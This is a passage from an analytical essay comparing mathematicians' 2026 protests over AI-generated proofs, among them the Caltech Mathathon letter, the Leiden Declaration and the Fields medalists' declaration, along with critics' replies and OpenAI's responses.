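The mentors are the most important change for limiting slop mathematics, because they can catch errors and bad writing before anyone else has to read the work. They are still mathematicians spending time on AI-generated proofs, but they have agreed to do it. The other teams will have only what they produced in a weekend. The organizers could keep that material from becoming a burden by not publishing it, or by requiring every team that publishes to post a proper preprint. Neither rule appears in Quanta Magazine's description.

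The two companies' departure removes their most direct influence over the event. The signatories also doubted that students would learn to engage critically with AI tools, and whether they do depends on what the mentors and judges ask of them.

As for the forty hours, a team that starts from a published proof has a head start on understanding it, and a selected team now has two months for the writing. The students' earlier plan for a second round allowed six months, but a mentor may help more than the extra time would. Teams that are not selected are no better off than before.

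On misinformation, the organizers changed the task and so accepted the critics' view that a mathematician's job includes explaining what others have already proved. A timed contest may still give outsiders the impression that research is a race, but that is true of many respectable mathematics competitions.

The new format also helps young mathematicians considerably. A hiring committee would find it hard to penalize a student for attending an event hosted by Tao's foundation in a format that a signatory of the letter suggested. But nobody has publicly promised that participation will do no harm, and it is unclear whether teams will control how their work is announced.

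The signatories had also asked the students to give up the event, but the students did not. Zhao now says the aim is "to heal the community through this event instead of dividing it."

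## How the letter compares with other mathematicians' protests of 2026

The two sides in the Mathathon dispute settled within three weeks, partly because the letter concerned a single event that a few students could change. Most of mathematicians' other published protests in 2026 were about the whole profession or the AI industry, so no small group could grant what the protesters wanted. Some mathematicians wanted rules for using AI in research, some wanted AI companies to behave differently, others told their colleagues not to work with the companies, and a few wanted mathematicians to stop using AI altogether. The Mathathon letter combines the second and third of these demands, since its signatories complained about the companies' conduct but asked students to give up an event that the companies were paying for.

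### The Leiden Declaration's rules for using AI

The most detailed of the protests is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which came out on June 2. It began at a conference on the mechanization of mathematics in September 2025, when about 60 people from ten countries met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. A working group of 16 then spent eight months on the text. One of them was Michael Harris, who writes Silicon Reckoner. According to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, the group published only after everyone agreed on every point. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, said that this "tested everyone's patience."

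The group named five features of mathematics that it thought AI was threatening: proofs that people can trust and understand, credit for named authors, arguments that anyone can check without proprietary equipment, evaluation by shared standards, and mathematicians' freedom to choose their own questions. On evaluation, it complained that companies announce results in press releases and blog posts on "market timelines," before other mathematicians can assess them. Jim Portegies, who convened the group, gave Sloman (2026) an example for *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof model had solved three hard competition problems, but its methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later. The letter's signatories made much the same complaint about evaluation three months after the group did.

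The Leiden Declaration contains 23 recommendations for mathematicians, institutions and governments:

- Eleven are for individual mathematicians. They should disclose their use of AI, search actively for the human sources behind an AI-generated idea, take responsibility for correctness, and enter only those partnerships that respect the declaration's values.
- Eight are for mathematical organizations and nonprofit funders. They should insist on peer-reviewed publication, support public laboratories that are independent of industry, and provide legal help to mathematicians who work with companies.
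- Four are for governments, which should regulate the AI industry, protect authors, pay for public computing and consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

The group asked much less of the companies, explaining that mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions. It asked that joint projects between mathematicians and industry meet the standards mathematicians expect of colleagues and let employees speak openly about company policy. Silicon Reckoner noted that the group did not ask for a ban on AI.

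These rules would have allowed someone to take part in the Mathathon if they disclosed the models they used and looked hard for earlier work. The rule about partnerships is less clear. The organizers would have had to decide whether Anthropic and OpenAI respected the declaration's values, and the working group left such judgments to the people involved. Mathematicians who supported the declaration could therefore have disagreed about the event.

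The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the main global organization for mathematics, endorsed the Leiden Declaration. The IMU's secretary general, Christoph Sorger, told members that he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence of it. The number of individual signatories grew from 2,616 in an early copy to 4,440 on the declaration's *Signatories* page.

The recommendations are voluntary. A journal can require its authors to disclose their tools, but OpenAI can publicize a theorem without one. Two months after the declaration, the company announced its ten August results on its own website, and Miller soon complained about the kind of missing attribution the working group had warned of.

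The group's rule that credit and responsibility should belong only to people is also hard to apply. It makes sense when a mathematician uses a model to check a lemma. But most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, and naming the person who typed it as the discoverer would give that person far too much credit. OpenAI named nobody, which left no person responsible for errors. It would be better to separate credit from responsibility, so that a person could vouch for a proof without claiming to have thought of it. Trombetti's ProofForum works roughly this way.

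Another difficulty is that the working group calls the literature a "mathematical commons" and encourages open science, but also wants authors to be able to keep their work out of training data. A critic could reply that theorems belong to everyone, so a company may learn from them as freely as a student does. The group's best answer is that people who use a commons still have obligations to one another, including the obligation to cite. This is a strong argument for better attribution but a weaker one for requiring consent, since mathematicians have never needed permission to learn from a published proof.

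A company that learns from free papers and then sells access to the result, however, is in a different position from a student. In *Mathematics and the LLM* (2026), an August letter written for the Notices of the American Mathematical Society, Marco Gualtieri of the University of Toronto accused the leading American AI companies of a "predatory stance" toward the institutions that had made their models possible. He thought their aim was "the privatization of all scientific inquiry." He still welcomed the technology, which he thought lets mathematicians query the whole literature and might free them from narrow specialization. His complaint was about ownership, which disclosure rules would do little to change.

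### The Fields medalists' declaration

The 25 Fields medalists wrote their declaration much more hurriedly, and Tao regretted that they had not had time to consult other mathematicians as widely as the Leiden group had. The 25 include all four winners from 2010 and all four from 2022. Le Monde published a French version the same day, September 11.

The medalists take the purpose of mathematics to be conceptual understanding, with famous problems serving as "landmarks and lighthouses" for measuring it. In the past, a solution was a reliable sign that somebody had found new insights and methods. Other mathematicians then worked through the new ideas in talks and discussions, simplifying them until, ideally, they could go into a textbook. Solving problems was therefore a useful proxy for understanding, but the medalists warn that people who forget it is only a proxy may pursue it in ways that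 undermine understanding.

The medalists feared that producing "true/false" statements ever faster could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas. Mathematicians often give students problems mainly to develop their skills, and a student gains less from a problem after a company has published the answer. The medalists also worried about what happens after an AI-generated proof is released, because its ideas need mathematicians willing to develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject. Without such people, they wrote, the ideas "would never become fully alive," and one generation would no longer teach the next.

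The medalists extended the argument to other professions. Years of training have traditionally produced both finished work and a person able to ask new questions, but AI can increasingly produce the work without training the person. The medalists accepted that AI might enhance genuine mathematical study, and thought the outcome would depend largely on who controls the technology.

The medalists' prediction about fertile ground is the weakest step in their argument, and they gave no example of it. Many solved problems have opened up fields, and the medalists did not explain why correct AI-generated solutions would more often have the opposite effect. The quality of OpenAI's manuscripts provides much better support for their point about writing and transmission.

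Like the letter, the declaration emphasizes haste, missing citations and harm to the young, but it differs on two important points. The letter's signatories doubted that AI could solve conjectures faster than people, whereas the medalists said at the outset that it could solve major problems in many fields. In June the Leiden group had worried about plausible but wrong proofs and exaggerated claims about AI's abilities, but by September the medalists were more worried about correct proofs.

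The medalists were also more cautious in their accusations than the letter's signatories. They named no company and wrote that rushed announcements raise "severe attribution and plagiarism questions." They said that mathematicians, companies and society must address these issues urgently, but they proposed no measures. A mathematician could therefore sign without taking a position on what anyone should do next, which probably helped the declaration gather over 7,200 signatures by September 16. Six days later, Hairer put the number at nearly 8,000.

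On September 16, another group raised a broader concern, that AI threatens humanity's survival. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, reported that 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had written to its president, Paul Nurse. They argued that mathematicians can see AI's progress for themselves and so know that the alarm is more than company hype. Tao supported them but was ineligible to sign because he had worked with the AI industry. Excluding people with such ties made the Fellows' testimony harder to dismiss as self-interested. However, AI's rapid improvement at mathematics does not by itself show that it threatens humanity's survival.

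### Mathematicians who disagreed with the medalists

Timothy Gowers of the Collège de France and Cambridge, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, declined to sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed with much of the letter and began with a story that supports it. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that the difference between two positive cubes is never a cube. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those numbers, and found that they end in a constant. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 give 7, 19, 37 and 61, then 12, 18 and 24, and finally 6 and 6. The differences for higher powers also end in a constant. He did not prove the theorem, but when he later studied polynomials he understood them better because he had discovered this himself.

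Gowers disagreed with the medalists about what motivates mathematicians. Some mainly want understanding and solve problems to get it, while others mainly want to solve problems and seek understanding because it helps. He had described this spectrum 25 years earlier in his essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*. He worried that the medalists had presented one end as the right attitude, and he did not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong.

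This is a fair criticism of the declaration's reasoning, but it does little to defend the companies. Someone who became a mathematician to solve problems has even more to lose when AI solves them first. Gowers accepted that there was a crisis and did not want to lead an opposing camp. He also suspected that most of the signatories cared less about what individuals understand than about the understanding a community builds together. If so, the medalists could have avoided his objection by writing only about the community.

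Gowers disclosed that he had contacts at OpenAI, had received early access to some models and could use its Pro models for free, though the company had never paid him. He leads a Cambridge group that tries to make computers prove theorems by imitating human reasoning. The success of language models had removed one of the group's main motivations, so he had reasons to resent AI as well as favor it.

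Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagreed much more strongly, in one of the two replies that Proofs and Prompts posted on September 18. Nguyen agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argued that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their idea of what understanding is, moving from geometric constructions to symbols, then to numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups, runs to thousands of pages, more than one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not studied. Nguyen argued that if they can build on one another's work in this way, they can build on machine-generated proofs that a computer has verified.

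Nguyen added that discovering mathematical truths has value even if people can't understand them. As for the lost prestige, finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific challenge with large rewards, and nobody now regrets having GPS. Learning that a celebrated problem needs only enough computing power is itself a discovery. A "village of mathematicians" may have to interpret what AI produces, which could force them to decide what is worth understanding.

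The argument about trust is convincing. A mathematician can safely use a formally verified theorem without reading its proof, and many will. The comparison with GPS is less convincing, because sailors wanted to know their position, but few people outside mathematics want the answers to most open problems in group theory. Nguyen also assumed that enough people would be willing to live in the village. The medalists worried that there might not be enough, because interpreting AI-generated proofs currently earns little credit and the work may appeal to fewer students.

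The classification of finite simple groups offers some evidence for the medalists' fear. In his November essay, Calegari recalled that Daniel Gorenstein announced a program for the classification in 1972 and declared it complete in 1983, but others filled a large gap only two decades later. Calegari called the result a huge success but in one respect a failure, because most mathematicians lost interest in the area once its famous problem was solved, even though rich questions remained, such as why the Monster, the largest exceptional simple group, exists. He compared OpenAI's October release to handing a group theorist of 1970 the whole proof, smudged and scattered over the floor.

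Calegari drew a hopeful lesson from this. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon undertook a revised version of the proof, and Calegari thought that AI-generated results now needed similar work and that departments should reward it when hiring. He also argued that work remains in a field after its central problems are solved, as it did in chemistry after the periodic table. But his own example suggests that people may leave a field even when it still has good questions. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25 medalists, found that OpenAI claimed proofs of every major open problem he had mentioned in public. Some students will probably avoid such a field, whatever work remains in it.

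Other critics thought the medalists should have criticized their own profession more. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc at LMU Munich and the other contributor to the Proofs and Prompts post, thought it obvious that corporations and mathematicians have different goals, and naïve to complain about it. Tao and others had spent years encouraging mathematicians to engage with AI. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months earlier. Tao had since come to think the situation had deteriorated markedly.

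Doğan's main point was that universities have long judged mathematicians by their lists of papers. He wrote that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it so efficiently. He thought the medalists had wasted a chance to demand reform. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, the computational biologist Lior Pachter (2026) also agreed with the medalists about the companies but denied that mathematicians had nurtured students and ideas with great care. He found it ironic that the medalists had criticized rushed announcements in a statement they admitted to rushing.

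These criticisms do not excuse the companies, since outsiders can still harm a profession that has bad incentives. They do suggest changes that mathematicians could make without anyone's permission. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Daniel Litt (2026) called for a "radical rethinking of our profession" so that its institutions deepen human understanding while AI takes over more of the proving. Gowers recommended the essay and called Litt one of the wisest commentators on the subject.

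Isabelle Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, made a more specific demand in *Slow Maths* (2026). She compared the use of AI to doping in sport and asked mathematicians to end the race to publish and to value an idea, a clear explanation or careful proofreading as much as the technical work that completes a proof. A reader replied under the essay that governments might cut mathematicians' funding if mathematics slowed down and lost touch with the other sciences, which are enthusiastic about AI. This is a serious problem, especially in the United States, and changing how departments hire would not solve it.

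### Refusing to work with the companies or use AI

Several prominent mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics the same week the letter and the medalists' declaration appeared. According to Howlett, they had started work on it before the Navier–Stokes announcement. Naomi Sweeting of MIT said mathematicians increasingly thought the existing relationship between mathematics and AI companies was "both harmful and short-sighted."

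On October 7, the day after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, AHM called for an end to collaboration with the company. Besides complaining about the advisory group, AHM objected that mathematicians had not asked for the work. It also denied that the release advanced mathematics at all, which is hard to defend when even Roman Sauer, an opponent of the Mathathon, found some of the solutions deeply creative.

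AHM did not define what counts as working with OpenAI. Taking a job there clearly does, and testing an unreleased model probably does. Paying for ChatGPT is harder to classify, and so is serving unpaid on a group that urges the company to behave better. A boycott works only if the company needs something from the people boycotting it. OpenAI can produce proofs without outside mathematicians, but it depends on them for credible praise and to explain why its results matter, so a large boycott could hurt it.

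Max Weinreich, whose plan for departmental AI committees Chu had endorsed, went further and argued for total opposition. Chu's August call for a moratorium on proving new theorems with language models was nearly as strict. Peter Scholze has adopted a similar rule for himself. Silicon Reckoner quoted him as saying that he thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI and avoids reading AI-generated text as best he can, just as he would not want AI to educate his children.

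A director of a Max Planck Institute can work more slowly than his rivals without endangering his career, but a postdoc looking for a job usually can't. The cooperation problem that Chu described therefore affects young mathematicians most, though total refusal is partly meant to protect them.

### What OpenAI did in answer

The advisory group AGMAI is the clearest case of a protest influencing a company's policy toward mathematicians in general. By Hairer's account, it grew out of OpenAI's response to the medalists' declaration. According to AGMAI, OpenAI approached some of the eventual members about an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to form an independent group instead and invited the others to join. The nine members include Gowers, Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. Another member, Melanie Matchett Wood, said in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor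 Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) that they would advise any AI company that wanted their help.

OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 21, announced that the model behind the company's Navier–Stokes proof had also resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The speed had surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians. The group's urgent first task was to advise the company on how to release the results, and it asked other mathematicians for suggestions.

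OpenAI said the group would not be responsible for advising it on the pace of its mathematical work, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. This helps to explain AHM's later complaint that OpenAI had ignored the group. The first recommendation, against testing advanced problems on internal models, was about that pace. OpenAI could therefore ignore it without breaking any promise, but the company had offered mathematicians a say only in what happened after the proofs existed.

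Hairer had foreseen much of this. He wrote that companies could ignore the group and would try to use whatever it said for publicity. He joined anyway, because he thought mathematicians who refused to explain how to do better could hardly complain about bad practice. He also feared that a refusal would let OpenAI portray them as "out of touch luddites." He had signed a declaration that called on companies to act, so he thought it would be hypocritical to turn down a channel for talking to one.

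The mathematician Jérôme Buzzi replied that companies that cared about academic standards could easily have hired academics to teach them. He thought mathematicians would do better to organize among themselves. The October release offers some support for his view. OpenAI released the papers 15 days after it announced the group, and Calegari found them "atrociously written" despite some tremendous ideas. But nobody outside OpenAI can compare them with what the company would have published without advice.

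OpenAI also pledged money, which Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) described on October 16 as an attempt to deal with mathematicians' anger. The $5 million is a third of what the company's Navier–Stokes effort would have cost a customer. The foundation could use it to pay for a good deal of checking and exposition. But none of the main protests had asked OpenAI for a donation, and critics like Chu regard gifts from AI companies as part of the problem.

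### How far the signatories overlap

Scholze is connected to more of these protests than almost anyone else. He signed the letter, was one of the 25 medalists, and called the Leiden text "a wonderful declaration, coming at the right time." He appears to be the only one of the 25 among the letter's first 35 signatories.

Nobody seems to have compared the full lists of signatories, so the overlap beyond the early names is hard to measure. The letter had 771 signatories by September 10, and the medalists' declaration had nearly 8,000 by September 22. Even if all 771 later signed the declaration, they would make up less than a tenth of its signatories. Most supporters of the declaration therefore had not signed the letter by September 10, though some may have done so later. But nearly everyone who signed the letter may also have supported the declaration.

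Few of the letter's first supporters appear to have been in the Leiden working group. Half of the group's 16 members worked in the Netherlands, Poland or Switzerland, but none of the letter's first 35 signatories did. The Leiden group grew out of a conference on technology, whereas the letter spread from Caltech through departments and fields that OpenAI's results had just affected.

Members of the advisory group also had ties to the protests. Hairer wrote the medalists' declaration with 24 others, and Camillo De Lellis signed it. InternetUA overlooked Hairer and called De Lellis the only member who had signed. Ulrike Tillmann, a vice president of the IMU, had written in support of the Leiden Declaration. Gowers, by contrast, had responded to both declarations in blog posts. OpenAI was thus hearing from some of its critics, though apparently not from anyone who wanted to refuse all contact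 with it.

None of this shows that the letter led to the other protests. The medalists had been talking for about a week when they published, so they probably began before Proofs and Prompts received the letter on September 8. AHM was also already under way. The simplest explanation for the timing is that all three groups were reacting to the same announcements that summer, and that Navier–Stokes made the last two protests more urgent.

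### What set the Caltech letter apart

The table lists the main collective protests, along with Gallagher's essay as an example of a demand for reform within the profession.

| Protest in 2026 | What it asked for | Of whom | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration, June 2 | Rules for using AI, and public regulation | Mostly mathematicians, their organizations and governments | 16 authors, the IMU and at least 4,440 signatories |
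| The Caltech letter, September 10 | An end to one sponsored event | The student organizers | 771 signatories at first, later about 2,000 or more |
| Fields medalists' declaration, September 11 | Urgent attention to the misalignment, with no specific measures | Mathematicians, companies and society | 25 medalists and nearly 8,000 signatories |
| Royal Society letter, September 16 | Recognition that AI is developing worryingly fast | The society's president | 42 Fellows at first |
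| AHM statement, October 7 | An end to work with OpenAI | Mathematicians | The association |
| Gallagher's essay, November 3 | An end to the race to publish | Mathematicians | The head of the French Mathematical Society |

The letter made by far the narrowest request, that the organizers suspend the Mathathon. Anyone could check whether they had done so, whereas it is hard to say when mathematicians will have addressed a misalignment or governments will have regulated enough. The request also put pressure on people who could respond. The students replied and OpenAI left on the day the letter appeared on the forum. The medalists waited ten days for an advisory group with no power over the company's research.

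But such a narrow request could have only a limited effect. Even if the organizers had canceled the event at once, OpenAI could still have released its October manuscripts and Anthropic could still have helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Following the Leiden recommendations would change far more, because they cover how mathematicians publish, hire and choose partners.

The letter's signatories were also alone in stating as fact that AI companies in general commit research misconduct. Gualtieri used the harsh phrase "predatory stance" but did not accuse anyone of a recognized research offense. AHM came closest when it mentioned that OpenAI was defending lawsuits over alleged plagiarism, but it did not say whether the allegations were true. The signatories did not need the accusation to oppose the Mathathon, because their concerns about unpaid checking, sponsorship and the forty-hour limit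 would have been just as strong if every company had cited its sources properly.
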